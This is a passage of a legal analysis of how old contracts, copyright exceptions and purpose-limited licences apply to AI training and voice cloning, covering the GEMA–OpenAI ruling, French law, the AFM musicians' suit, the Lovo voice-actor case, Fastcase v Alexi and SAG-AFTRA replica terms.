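The composer Matthias Hornschuh (2023), in *Urheberrecht & generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, asked whether training is text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, or a new type of use. Section 44b of the Act allows copying for text and data mining without payment unless the rights holder has reserved the right. If training is only mining and the rights holder has made no reservation, the developer needs no licence and the age of the contract is irrelevant. But many rights holders make reservations, and VG WORT, the German collecting society for authors and publishers of texts, holds that a developer then needs a licence in any case.

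The most relevant ruling is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), a Munich regional court's decision in a suit by GEMA, the German music collecting society, against two OpenAI companies. GEMA's lawyers had used simple questions to get recognisable lyrics of nine German songs from ChatGPT. The court accepted that section 44b can cover the copying needed to assemble training data, but held that it did not cover lyrics the model had memorised, which it treated as copies in the model's parameters, much as an MP3 file is a copy of a song.

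OpenAI also argued that the rights holders had consented by putting the lyrics online. It said that since 2018 the usual uses of online text had included developing large language models. GEMA replied that neither the public nor rights holders had been aware of such models before November 2022. The court rejected OpenAI's argument, holding that training is not a usual type of use (*Nutzungsart*, the statutory word) that a rights holder must expect.

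The ruling gives only a little support to the view that training is a separate type of use, because the judges were discussing implied consent and did not have to apply section 31a. It also does not settle when training became a known use, since a use can be known even if not everyone who publishes a text online should expect it. The case has also gone to appeal.

The way rights holders trade is better evidence. In late 2024 the songwriters in the GEMA case signed new agreements giving GEMA the exclusive right to use their lyrics in AI systems, including for training, fine-tuning and output. Their stated aim was to avoid legal uncertainty. GEMA wanted the agreements for a lawsuit, so they may show only careful drafting. Still, AI developers are a separate group of buyers, and a language model does not replace a songbook the way a DVD replaced a cassette. Training for generative AI is therefore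 probably a new type of use under the usual test.

It is harder to decide when AI uses became known. The Munich court agreed with OpenAI that European lawmakers knew about training on data in 2018, when the European Commission published a paper on AI. But the knowledge of officials in Brussels is weak evidence of what novelists knew. German lawyers usually ask when people in the trade concerned recognised that a use had economic importance. They commonly date knowledge of digital publishing to the early or mid-1990s, depending on the trade. On this test, November 2022 is a reasonable date for novelists, but it may be too late for voice actors, who encountered synthetic speech earlier.

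The choice between 2018 and 2022 affects contracts signed in those years, but none of the novelist's three. A court could affect hers by describing training more broadly, as computer analysis of text. The company could then argue that people already knew of this use by 1 January 2008. If they did, her right to object for the 1995 novel expired at the end of 2008.

A developer that relies on the wrong reading takes a financial risk. In *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), a case about musical works, the same court, LG München I, ordered the defendant to disclose its turnover from the infringing acts and held it liable for the claimant's losses.

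### The French requirement of a share

French law deals with unknown uses by regulating what the contract must contain when the parties sign. Under article L131-3 of the *Code de la propriété intellectuelle*, an author's assignment must mention each right separately and state the extent, purpose, place and duration of its exploitation. Article L131-6 allows an assignment to cover forms of exploitation that were unforeseeable or unforeseen at the date of the contract, but only if the clause granting them is express and gives the author a corresponding share of the profits.

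A clause like the actor's would probably fail this test if a novelist had signed it. "Hereafter devised" may be express enough, but a flat fee gives no share of later profits. The novelist would keep the new use without having to answer a letter or meet a deadline. (The article concerns authors' works, so it does not directly protect a narrator's performance.)

The French rule has its own weakness because both sides must agree on a share before anyone knows what the use is worth. Ten per cent is easy to calculate on e-book sales but not on the profits from one novel among millions in a training set, for which the developer may have no separate figure.

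### Notice to millions of authors

One objection to the German scheme is that it was designed for a publisher with a list of authors. A developer that wants to use a million old books would need a million authors' addresses, and would have to wait three months and then remove every book whose author refused. Revocation after training has started may achieve little because, as OpenAI told the Munich court, developers cannot yet make a model unlearn particular content.

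The Act makes some allowance for this. The publisher can use the last address it has, and authors may not revoke in bad faith where many works form a whole that is usable in the new way only if all of them are included. That exception would suit a film or an encyclopaedia, but it fits a training set poorly, because a training set works well without any particular novel.

In practice, collecting societies can replace individual letters with one decision by their members. VG WORT had already done something similar for digital publishing. Clause 22 of its *Wahrnehmungsvertrag Verlag* (2024), the standard contract with publishers, covers the online use of contributions to printed collections. It applies in full to contributions that appeared when such use was still unknown, and to later ones only if there is no individual agreement.

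In June 2024 VG WORT's members voted to let it license works for some AI uses. Politik & Kultur's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) describes the likely customers as companies in Germany that want to build internal systems from material such as specialist publications. Authors and publishers could object until the end of November 2024, and Robert Staats explains in *Update KI* that VG WORT cannot license the works of those who did. The licence does not cover public chatbots. GEMA has proposed a much wider licence for music, which would charge for both training and later uses of the output, such as background music.

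This makes payment far easier to organise, but it weakens the right to refuse. An author who missed the 2024 deadline may not have had any particular company or project in mind. According to VG WORT's *Wortreport 2024* (2024), after the licence ends, licensees may continue to use what they have already developed. The grant also waives claims against licensees that internally use an AI system that another company trained on the author's work without permission. A society cannot represent authors who never joined it.

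Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, goes further and proposes a levy on generative AI, with collecting societies distributing the money to rights holders. Under a levy, the novelist could receive money for her 1995 book without anyone having to find her address, but she would be paid whether or not she had agreed to the use.

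## Session musicians and the clause on new uses of recordings

American session musicians, whom record companies hire to play behind a featured artist, already have a contract that works somewhat like a levy. It lets the company use their recordings in new ways and promises them payment when it does. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, is suing Universal Music Group and two Warner labels over AI, and the main question in the case is whether that promise is binding before the two sides have agreed on a price.

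### The deals with Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate songs from written prompts. In June 2024 Universal, Warner and other record companies sued both for training on their recordings without permission. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* reports that Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed platform with it, and that Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Universal has no deal with Suno. On 18 September 2026 Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit against Suno over another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

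The union sued in a New York federal court on 5 June 2026. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed on 24 July, alleges that the licences cover thousands of recordings made under the union's agreement. It also alleges that the labels have paid the musicians nothing and refused to identify the recordings. The union has not seen the licences, so it bases many of its allegations about them on press statements.

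The dispute is over the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2024), and the union does not argue that the labels lacked permission. Warner cited the published 2017 to 2020 text to the court, although the parties signed the current version in March 2023. Article 26 treats the company as the author and owner of everything the musicians record and lets it exploit the results "in any and all media, whether now known or hereafter invented". Because the label owns the recording outright, a session guitarist cannot easily use the voice actor's argument that "media" does not include training, and has to rely on Article 21.

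### What Article 21(a) promises

Article 21(a) applies when a company uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement", including recordings made as far back as January 1954. The company must pay the musicians "an amount equal to all payments" they would have been due under "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" if they had originally made the recording for the new purpose. Before such a use, the company must tell the union which records it will use and how it intends to use them.

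The clause names no technology, but it requires the company to notify the union, find the union agreement that covers the new purpose, and pay the wages set there. The American Federation of Musicians' *New Use Agreements* says, for example, that when an album track is used in a commercial, the musicians on it should receive what they would have earned at a recording session for a commercial. If the track is used in a film, the union's film agreements set the amount, unless the licence fee is low.

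The parties later agreed special rates for some uses. The 2017 text includes these:

| Use of the recording | Payment |
|---|---|
| Video game, flat licence fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee, paid to pension and trust funds |
| Video game, flat licence fee of $30,000 or more | $198 to each musician who does not receive royalties, plus a pension contribution |
| Film or television in the US or Canada, licence fee of $7,500 or less | 7% of the label's revenue or $165, whichever is greater, plus a pension payment |
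| Web series, photo slide shows and similar online uses | 3% of the label's revenue |
| Commercial made and used abroad | 4% of the label's revenue, with a minimum of $150 and a maximum of $3,500 |

If a label licenses a track with ten session players to a game for $40,000, the players share $1,980 before pension contributions, or about 5% of the fee. A $5,000 television licence produces $350 for the whole band, which goes to two industry funds instead of directly to the players.

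Some of these rates came out of a dispute much like the present one. Warner's lawyer told the court in July that the parties had disagreed about whether any union agreement covered video games and foreign licences, and had settled the matter in bargaining. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* quotes his account, which the union now cites as evidence that it was unclear what the clause covered before the parties agreed those rates.

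The agreement's side letters show what the union gave up in return. In October 2011 it waived all claims against the labels for earlier new-use payments on video games, consumer products and new media. In April 2017 it signed a similar waiver for every category that then had a special rate. It kept some rights to pursue the companies that had taken the licences. If the AI talks end the same way, session musicians may get nothing from the labels for the late 2025 deals.

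### Whether a missing rate means no payment

In a letter to the court on 10 July, Warner Music Group (2026) argued that Article 21 "merely points to other agreements", and that the label owes nothing because no union agreement sets a rate for AI training. Warner added that Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed in March 2023, and that a judge may not write the terms of a collective agreement for them. Universal also relies on the missing rate, arguing that a payment "measured by an agreement that does not exist" is no payment.

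The union conceded at a hearing on 21 July that no agreement contains a rate for AI, but it maintains that the clause covers every new use. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) reports the union's account of a 1999 deal, in which the labels agreed to pay musicians in exchange for the freedom to reuse recordings for purposes unknown at the time. The union says the labels' reading would let them keep that freedom without paying for it.

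Unusually for a dispute about an old contract, both sides agree that the agreement does not cover generative AI as a purpose, but they disagree about whether the labels must still pay. The labels' reading is more literal, since the clause sets the payment by reference to another agreement and no such agreement exists for generative AI. But "shall pay" has no exception for uses without a rate. Under the labels' reading, a label oddly owes a full session payment for licensing a track for a commercial, which anyone could have foreseen, but nothing for licensing it for a use nobody foresaw. If the union is right about 1999, the musicians were supposed to be paid mainly for unforeseen uses.

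The union has also proposed existing rates that a court could use. Union agreements already cover streaming songs and putting them in films, and people may do both with AI-generated songs. This might justify some payment for the output, but it would be hard to tell which musicians had contributed to a given song, and there would still be no rate for training. The union also relies on the agreement's sampling provisions, which cover encoding part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. This comparison is weak for training because a trained model does not normally play back its training recordings. It is stronger for Udio's planned service, reportedly called Starstruck, where users will choose a particular artist and recording and then make a cover or remix.

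The union emphasizes that the labels warned in their own 2024 complaints that AI music would "dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". This is embarrassing for the labels, but it isn't good evidence of what Article 21 means, because a company can believe both that unlicensed AI music harms musicians and that its contract sets no rate for licensed AI music.

### The duty to notify

The union's claim about notice looks stronger than its claim for money. Warner argues that labels must give notice only when another agreement supplies a rate, because otherwise they would have to report every licence they grant, which would be absurd. The union answers that a company could then avoid liability for failing to give notice simply by not giving it.

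Article 21 requires notice of "such a 'new use'", and the preceding words describe a use for a purpose the agreement does not cover, without making notice depend on a rate. The result Warner calls absurd is not very far from what the 2017 text already requires. Under Article 24, a company that sells or licenses a recording must tell the union within 60 days which recording it was, who bought or licensed it, and for what purpose. The union's complaint relies on Article 21 and on the standard notice form, which is used for both articles.

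Even without any payment, notice would tell the union which members' work the labels had licensed. The words "must first provide" can also be read as making notice a condition of the label's right to make the new use at all, much like the ASCAP condition in Stravinsky's contract with Disney. The union does not press this reading in its complaint. It seeks damages and declarations that the labels broke the agreement, but not an order stopping the licences.

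### Where the case stands

Universal moved to dismiss the suit on 5 August 2026, and Warner Records and Atlantic followed on 14 August. The union filed its opposition on 4 September, and the last briefs were due on 11 September. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reported on 15 September that Judge Edgardo Ramos was reviewing the motions. The music trade press had reported no ruling by early December.

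At this stage the union argues only that the clause is ambiguous and that its own reading is plausible. If Ramos agrees, the case continues and the labels may have to disclose their AI licences, but the musicians will not yet have won any money. If he dismisses the case, the musicians will have to bargain for AI payments.

His questions in July do not clearly favour either side. He asked the labels why they shouldn't pay that music's authors. He also compared AI to sampling in rap, which he said unions, artists and labels had eventually settled through negotiation.

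### When the parties cannot agree a price

According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*, Ramos summarised Universal's position as being that it must "sit down with AFM or the artists" and work out their share, and Universal's lawyer agreed. So the labels themselves accept that the musicians have at least a right to negotiate. How much that right helps the musicians depends on what happens if the talks fail.

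The agreement has no arbitration procedure. Article 28 provides for a meeting each October to discuss disputes, but does not specify who decides if the meeting fails. A side letter to the 2006–2009 agreement dealt with payment for new digital platforms in more detail. Either side could start 90 days of talks, and if these failed, each could use its rights under federal labour law, which include going on strike in some circumstances.

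The label owns the recordings and does not need the musicians' consent, so it can go on licensing them during the dispute and loses little from delay. The musicians can press the label mainly by refusing future work, which protects some of them much better than others. A guitarist with sessions booked next month can threaten not to play, but one who retired after recording in 1965 has no work to withhold and depends on younger members to bargain for him. The waivers of 2011 and 2017 suggest that old claims are among the first things a union will trade for better future terms.

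The amount owed also depends heavily on how it is calculated. In a hypothetical deal, a label licenses 5,000 recordings, each with eight session players, for $100 million. If every player received one ordinary session fee at the 2018 rate of $421.15, the label would owe about $16.8 million. At the 3% rate for online uses, it would owe $3 million. Article 21 does not specify which method a judge should use, which supports the labels' view that this is a matter for bargaining but does not imply that the right price is zero.

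The drafters could have avoided this problem by naming a percentage that applies until the parties agree on another, or an arbitrator to set the price. German law reaches a similar result by giving authors a claim to equitable remuneration without fixing a rate in advance. The singers' union, SAG-AFTRA, has already bargained for some AI terms in its contract with the labels. According to its *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label that releases a purely synthetic vocal must pay streaming royalties into a fund as though a person had sung it. Like Article 21, this term borrows an existing rate, but it specifies which rate applies.

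### Featured artists

Featured artists have more say over some AI uses than session musicians do. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026) reports that the major labels have promised to ask artists to opt in mainly for voice clones and mash-ups. The labels seem to plan to include everyone by default in general training. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner said its Suno deal would give artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. That promise covers what the model produces, so an artist could have this control even if the model trained on the whole catalogue.

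Artists' groups doubt that even this consent is always real. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes an open letter in which organisations from North America, Europe and Australasia say that some artists with existing contracts have received letters opting them into AI uses unless they object. The organisations also say that new artists must accept broad AI clauses to get a contract.

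Session players have no reported opt-in of either kind. If a singer lets Udio's users remix one of her songs, the drummer's performance becomes available along with her voice, whether or not he agrees. The singer can bargain over her voice and name, which users want. The drummer has no copyright in the recording either, and Warner points out that any right he has to payment is "purely contractual".

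## Permission given for research only: Lovo's voice actors and Fastcase's database

The session musicians' agreement lets a label use a recording for almost anything, so the dispute there is about money. Other permissions name a single purpose and exclude everything else. Such a limit should suit people who cannot predict technology, because a narrator who sells recordings "for research only" has ruled out a voice clone even if she has never heard of one. Two American lawsuits show how much protection this gives. Two voice actors sued Lovo, a speech software company, over recordings it had promised to use only internally. The legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi, which had licensed Fastcase's court decisions for "internal research purposes" and went on to sell an AI research service.

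### The messages on Fiverr

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Lovo sells subscriptions to Genny, a text-to-speech program. The allegations below come from the actors' complaint. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) had to assume they were true because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence.

In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" approached Sage on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user replied that they were "test scripts for radio ads", that they would "only be consumed internally", and that they would therefore "not require rights of any sort". She asked whether they would be broadcast, and the user repeated the answer. She delivered the recordings and Lovo paid her $400. The actors allege that tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

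In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only", and told him the research would be internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would use the scripts only for that project, and for confirmation that nobody would repurpose them in a different order. The user agreed to both, and Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200.

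Lehrman seems to have worried that someone would cut up his recording and rearrange the words, which was probably the closest thing to speech synthesis he could imagine. His broader question about any other use protects him better because he did not have to foresee the technology to ask it.

In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. The narrator was a Genny voice called "Kyle Snow", which the complaint describes as the program's default voice. Sage then found that Lovo was selling a clone of her own voice as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had played one of her real recordings alongside the clone in a pitch to investors in early 2020. After the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but called its use "fully permissioned". It said sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices, but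 the actors allege that both remained available.

Lovo claims permission under Fiverr's standard terms, which let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever and "for any purpose except for commercials, radio, television and internet commercial spots". Buyers pay extra for the right to promote a product with the recording or to broadcast it, and Lovo bought neither right. Without the messages, Lovo would have a fairly good argument that it could train a model, since training is neither an advertisement nor a broadcast. But Oetken found it plausible that the messages had overridden the standard terms. He left the question open because the answer depends on facts such as whether the parties accepted those terms before or after they exchanged the messages.

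### The ruling on each claim

In July 2025 Oetken decided which of the actors' claims could continue. He did not decide whether Lovo had done what they alleged.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The messages could amount to a written contract, with the screen names as signatures |
| Right of publicity, under New York's Civil Rights Law | Continues | The law requires written consent to use a living person's voice in advertising or trade, and "voice" includes a clone |
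| Consumer protection, under New York law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights, but state law could make them liable for using the voices |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors sell their voices as a service and had not shown that the voices work mainly as a brand |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Continues | Lovo used part of the real recording to promote its product |
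| Copyright, for training | Dismissed, but the actors may amend | The complaint never explained what training is or how it works |
| Copyright, for the clones | Dismissed | A new recording that imitates an old one does not infringe its copyright |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The alleged lie was a promise in the contract, and the actors had not shown the kind of loss that fraud law compensates |

He also dismissed claims for contributory copyright infringement, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition.

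The ruling on clones applies section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the soundalike rule, to AI. If other judges follow it, the voice actor with the 2012 contract could not use copyright to stop a synthetic version of her voice, even if she had kept the copyright in every recording. New York's Civil Rights Law would help her much more because it requires written consent. A contract that doesn't mention her voice would not give the company that consent, so the company would have to argue that a word like "edit" in the 2012 clause does.

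Lovo argued that this law could not cover clones of living people, because New York had added a separate section on digital replicas that covers only the dead. Oetken answered that the state's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a person's "portrait", so the legislature did not need to add a section for the living. The law gives people one year to sue, and Lovo had first published the clones well before that period. But Genny keeps producing new clips in the actors' voices, and Oetken thought each might count as a new publication.

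The training claim failed only because of how the actors had written it, and Oetken thought they might easily fix it. He did not decide whether training was fair use, but in a footnote he considered Lovo's argument that Fiverr's terms had licensed the training. He found it plausible that the terms had not, since the actors alleged that academic voice research does not include building commercial AI models, and making test scripts for radio ads plainly does not either.

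### Fastcase's licence and Alexi's new products

Alexi, a Toronto company then called Alexsei, began by selling legal memos. A customer sent in a question, software found relevant passages in court decisions, and Alexi's staff checked the memo before sending it. On 6 December 2021 Fastcase licensed its collection of American court decisions to Alexi, with daily updates.

The agreement opens by describing the data as being for "Alexsei's legal memos". Section 1.7, which Fastcase (2026) quotes in a court brief, limits Alexi to "internal research purposes". It rules out "commercial purposes" and any use that competes with Fastcase. Section 2.2 bars Alexi from selling, licensing, publishing, copying or otherwise distributing the data without written consent.

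Alexi's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the product changed. Memos checked by staff usually took several hours. In October 2023 Alexi introduced Instant Memos, which software wrote without human review, generally within 200 seconds. A chat product followed in February 2024. Alexi added Advanced Legal Reasoning in January 2025. Customers type a question into a single box, receive an answer that cites cases, and can ask follow-up questions. They can also open the full text of the cited cases on Alexi's site.

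In October 2025 Fastcase's parent company, vLex, accused Alexi of breaking the agreement. Fastcase ended the licence a month later and sued. On 18 December Judge Richard Leon refused Alexi's emergency request to restore its access, finding the harm it feared "too speculative", according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). In June 2026 both sides asked him to decide the contract claims without a trial, and he scheduled a hearing for 8 July. LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) sets out their arguments, which, unlike the Lovo ruling, draw on documents and sworn testimony. Much of that evidence is blacked out in the public filings, and the two sides describe it very differently.

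### What the restrictions cover

The parties disagree most about the word "internal". Fastcase takes it to mean research by Alexi's own team. On this view, a customer who asks Alexi's chat service a series of questions is doing the research, even though the software runs on Alexi's servers. Alexi replies that only its software searches the data, and that customers receive a written analysis, as they always have. As LawSites reports, Alexi also points out that the agreement does not contain the word "human".

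Alexi's argument works well for Instant Memos, because removing the staff reviewer changed who wrote the memo but gave customers no more access to Fastcase's data than before. The argument works less well for the chat service, and it does not explain the full-text cases, because a customer reading a court decision on Alexi's site is using the data directly.

The ban on "commercial purposes" cannot be read literally, because Alexi sold memos from the start and that reading would have forbidden the only use for which it wanted the data. Alexi takes its narrower reading from the Fastcase employee who wrote the agreement. He described the restrictions as preventing "bulk sale" of the data and stopping Alexi from offering it through a traditional research product. Alexi adds that Fastcase drafted every term, which may count against Fastcase if Leon finds the wording ambiguous. Even then, the employee's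 description would leave open whether a chat service is close enough to a traditional research product to be barred.

The ban on copying has a similar problem, because Fastcase supplied the decisions as raw data, which Alexi could hardly use without storing a copy. But displaying the cases to customers looks much more like publishing them. Alexi says a Fastcase executive approved this by telephone in 2022 and that Fastcase did not object for years, but section 2.2 requires written consent.

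Alexi argues that it does not compete with Fastcase because its customers cannot search court decisions themselves, as Fastcase's can. The products do differ in this way, but they may still compete, since a lawyer who gets a good answer from Alexi may not need to search Fastcase. Alexi also says Fastcase has not shown that it lost a single subscriber. Fastcase's owners, vLex and Clio, now sell AI research tools that resemble Alexi's more closely. But neither company signed the 2021 agreement, and according to Alexi, Fastcase does not claim that competing with those tools was a breach.

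### Whose purpose counts

When permission is limited to a purpose, the two sides may have had different purposes in mind. In the Lovo case, the contract claim depends on the purpose the buyer stated. A secret plan to sell clones would not widen Lovo's permission, and the actors' private assumptions would not have narrowed it. The actors have a contract claim because they asked questions and kept the replies. A third narrator who sold Lovo the same kind of recording without asking anything would have had to rely mainly on New York's publicity law.

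The written Fastcase agreement defines Alexi's purpose, but the two sides interpret the definition differently. Fastcase interprets it by the product Alexi was selling in 2021, and says it charged a discounted price for start-ups to support that product alone. Alexi interprets it by the product it was trying to build at the time, and says Fastcase always knew that Alexi aimed to automate legal memos fully.

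Alexi's existing product is the better guide to what the price covered, but its stated aim is a better guide to what Fastcase had reason to expect, so neither settles the whole case. A publisher that knows its customer wants to replace human reviewers can easily write "human-reviewed" into the licence. Alexi's aim therefore supports allowing automated memos, but it is weaker support for a chat service that produces charts, letters and contract clauses, as Fastcase says Alexi's does.

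Another term somewhat supports Fastcase's position. It let any company that bought Alexi also buy Fastcase's entire archive of decisions "with no restrictions". The parties apparently priced unrestricted use separately, which suggests they did not think Alexi already had it.

### When research becomes a product

"Research" means different things in the two cases. For Fastcase and Alexi, it means looking up the law to answer a client's question, which lawyers are paid to do. Lehrman's buyer described academic study. A technology company might also use the word for developing its own products. If the buyer had written only "research purposes", Lovo could have argued that building a speech model was research and that selling it simply came afterwards. The words "internal" and "academic", along with the promise of no other use, make that argument very hard.

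The harder problem is that a model trained for research can be put to other uses once the research is over. Surprisingly, Fastcase accepts in a footnote that training on its data would not have broken the agreement if only Alexi's team had used the resulting tool to prepare memos. On this view, whether the training was allowed depends on who later uses the tool, so it can't be judged from the training alone. The concession does Fastcase little harm, because a tool used only inside Alexi wouldn't take customers from Fastcase.

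Such a rule would be risky for a voice actor. Once a company has an internal model that can speak in her voice, only its promise prevents it from selling the model, and she may not discover a breach unless she happens to hear herself. Lehrman's agreement is stricter because it limits how the recordings themselves can be used. If the allegations are true, Lovo broke the agreement as soon as it trained a commercial model on his recordings, before any customer chose the Kyle Snow voice.

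But a strict limit on how the material is used need not cover everything a company learns from it. Suppose Lovo had used Lehrman's recordings only to study how fast listeners like a narrator to speak, and had then adjusted the speed of its other voices. Lehrman would have little to complain about, because the product would contain a finding about listeners and nothing recognisable of him. A clone, by contrast, gives customers what he sells. The sensible line is between general knowledge gained from research and a product that substitutes for the material.

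By that test, Alexi's position is mixed. Its written analysis is a product of research, although it may replace some of Fastcase's searches. The full text of a decision is the licensed material itself. (It is also a public document, which is why Fastcase relies on its contract here and not on copyright.)

### Notice of a change in the business

Fastcase complains that Alexi changed its use of the data "without notice". Proskauer notes that the original complaint also alleges that Alexi never tried to renegotiate. But Fastcase bases its contract claim on sections 1.7 and 2.2, not on a separate duty to report new products. A purpose limit does not create such a duty by itself. The licensee has nothing to report if the new product falls within the purpose, and if it falls outside, notice is not enough because the licensee needs permission. The session musicians' agreement, by contrast, expressly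 requires the label to give notice of a new use.

Notice can still matter as evidence, because if a licensor knows about a new use for years and says nothing, the licensee can more easily argue that both sides understood the license to allow it. Alexi has good evidence of this kind for its memos. A vLex executive took a trial subscription in September 2023 and received a 29-page AI-generated memo. That autumn, Fastcase and vLex gave Alexi's chief executive an award for an AI tool trained on more than 30 million pairs of legal questions and answers.

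Both events came before Alexi launched its chat product in February 2024, so they are weaker evidence that Fastcase accepted that product. If Alexi had sent Fastcase a short email at the launch, silence would have supported Alexi's reading, and an objection would have warned Alexi before it built its business on the new service. The obvious reason not to send one is that Fastcase might have refused. Judge Friendly thought Warner might have avoided asking Bartsch for television rights by name for the same reason.

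Section 5.2 lets a party end the agreement for a serious breach only after giving the other party 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix the breach. Alexi says Fastcase's October 2025 letter never mentioned automated memos, the chat service or the display of cases, so Alexi could not know what to change. Fastcase answers that the letter identified a commercial product that competed with its own, and that Alexi refused to change anything. A licensee accused of breaking a purpose limit especially needs a detailed notice, because the fix could be anything from removing a link to closing the product.

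Alexi also says the accusation was a pretext. Clio agreed in June 2025 to buy vLex, including Fastcase, for $1 billion, and learned just before signing that a buyer of Alexi could acquire the archive. Alexi says Fastcase asked it to give up that option for nothing, then sent the breach letter within days after Alexi refused. Fastcase disputes this and argues that under District of Columbia law, a real breach justifies ending the contract whatever the motive. If Fastcase is right about the law, the timing matters only if it casts doubt on whether there was a breach.

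Clio is now in another dispute over notice. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a 2017 licence for court decisions held by ROSS, a legal research company that closed in 2021. ROSS wants its updates to resume and says it never received the 30 days' notice its contract requires. In October 2026, Clio asked a court to rule that years without payment had released it from the contract, even if no one had formally cancelled it. An early letter from either side might have prevented this dispute too. Data licences often outlast the businesses that signed them.

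### Deception and uses nobody foresaw

The same breach can happen in two ways. A buyer may promise to use material only for research while already planning to sell a product made from it, or it may make the promise honestly and break it later, after technology or its own business changes.

Several facts in the Lovo case point to deception. Both buyers hid their connection with Lovo and gave specific assurances in answer to direct questions. An article that Oetken cites reported the launch of Lovo's voice-over platform in April 2020, a month before its employee told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research. Lovo was showing investors a clone of Sage's voice within months of telling her that her recordings would stay internal. Lovo may have wanted only test scripts from Sage at first and then changed its mind, but that explanation is much less convincing for Lehrman. These facts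 do not prove what Lovo intended, and the ruling did not decide it.

Speech synthesis was therefore new to the actors, who say they had no idea what it was, but not to the buyer. In the older licence cases, American judges counted evidence that people already knew of television or home video at signing in the film company's favour, because the owner could have asked for an exception. In the Lovo case, evidence that the technology existed helps the actors instead, because it suggests that Lovo knew what it might do with the recordings and told them otherwise.

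The actors still lost their fraud claim. New York courts treat an insincere promise to keep to a contract as a breach of contract, not a separate fraud. Fraud damages also cover only what victims lost, not what they might have earned, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. But Oetken counted Lovo's alleged concealment as a reason the actors had not brought their copyright claims too late.

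In principle, deception could also invalidate the actors' consent, leaving Lovo without permission even for research. But the actors have more to gain from holding Lovo to the agreement, because it contains the promise Lovo allegedly broke.

There is much less sign that Alexi deceived Fastcase when they signed their agreement, 11 months before ChatGPT's release. Alexi's technology could not yet produce reliable memos without human help, and Alexi says it was open about wanting to reach that point. Fastcase does accuse Alexi of secretly changing how it used the data, but that accusation concerns Alexi's conduct after signing.

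Automated memos were already an open ambition in 2021, so Fastcase had a fair chance to exclude them. An open-ended chat service is closer to a use that neither side considered. Proskauer considers it unsettled whether a court should read the licence narrowly to exclude uses unknown in 2021. A narrow reading seems fairer for the chat service than for the memos, particularly if Fastcase did give a discount for a limited product. It would also harm Alexi less than it would harm someone with a permanent licence. Alexi says the agreement ran until at least the end of 2026, so the two companies would soon have had to discuss new terms anyway.

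## SAG-AFTRA and the laws on digital replica clauses

Film actors fought over new uses of their work long before AI. In the 1950s Hollywood studios began selling old cinema films to television, and most of the actors received nothing extra because the studios had paid them once, for the original work. In March 1960 the Screen Actors Guild went on strike for a share of the television money.

Under the settlement, about six weeks later, actors would receive residuals, which are further payments for later showings, on films made from 1960 onwards. For films made between 1948 and 1960, the studios paid a lump sum of $2.25 million, which the guild put towards a new pension and health plan. The studios paid nothing for films made before 1948, so actors who had done most of their work in the 1940s gained very little. The settlement left open whether the old contracts covered television, but going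 to court was unlikely to help these actors. In 1982 a federal judge in New York ruled against Mickey Rooney, who had sued over television and video uses of his early films, because his contracts had given the studios very broad rights.

The guild's successor, SAG-AFTRA, has taken a firmer position on digital replicas. It maintains that some permissions its members signed before its AI agreements have no effect. California and New York have also passed laws that cancel certain replica clauses for everyone.

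### Consent and pay in the 2023 agreement

SAG-AFTRA represents American film, television and video game performers. It went on strike against the film studios for nearly four months in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting agreement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), covers two kinds of digital replicas of principal actors. An "employment-based" replica comes from an actor's work on a particular film, typically through a scan of the face and body. An "independently created" replica appears in a film the actor isn't working on, and may come from existing footage or recordings.

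A studio that wants to scan an actor must normally ask at least 48 hours ahead, and the actor has to sign or initial the consent separately. The studio needs consent again before the replica performs anything the actor did not record, and this consent must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The agreement does not define that phrase. "Your replica will speak two added lines in the courtroom scene" would almost certainly be specific enough, while "any use in connection with the picture" almost certainly would not. Many real descriptions will fall between these examples.

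The studio must ask the actor again before using the replica in another film, and it generally cannot ask when it first hires them. This protects actors who would otherwise agree just to get the job. The studio can ask at hiring if the films belong to a named series, such as a trilogy, but each film needs its own description.

Studios do not need consent for ordinary editing or for changes that leave the performance "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2023 agreement also let them alter an actor's lips and voice for foreign-language versions without consent.

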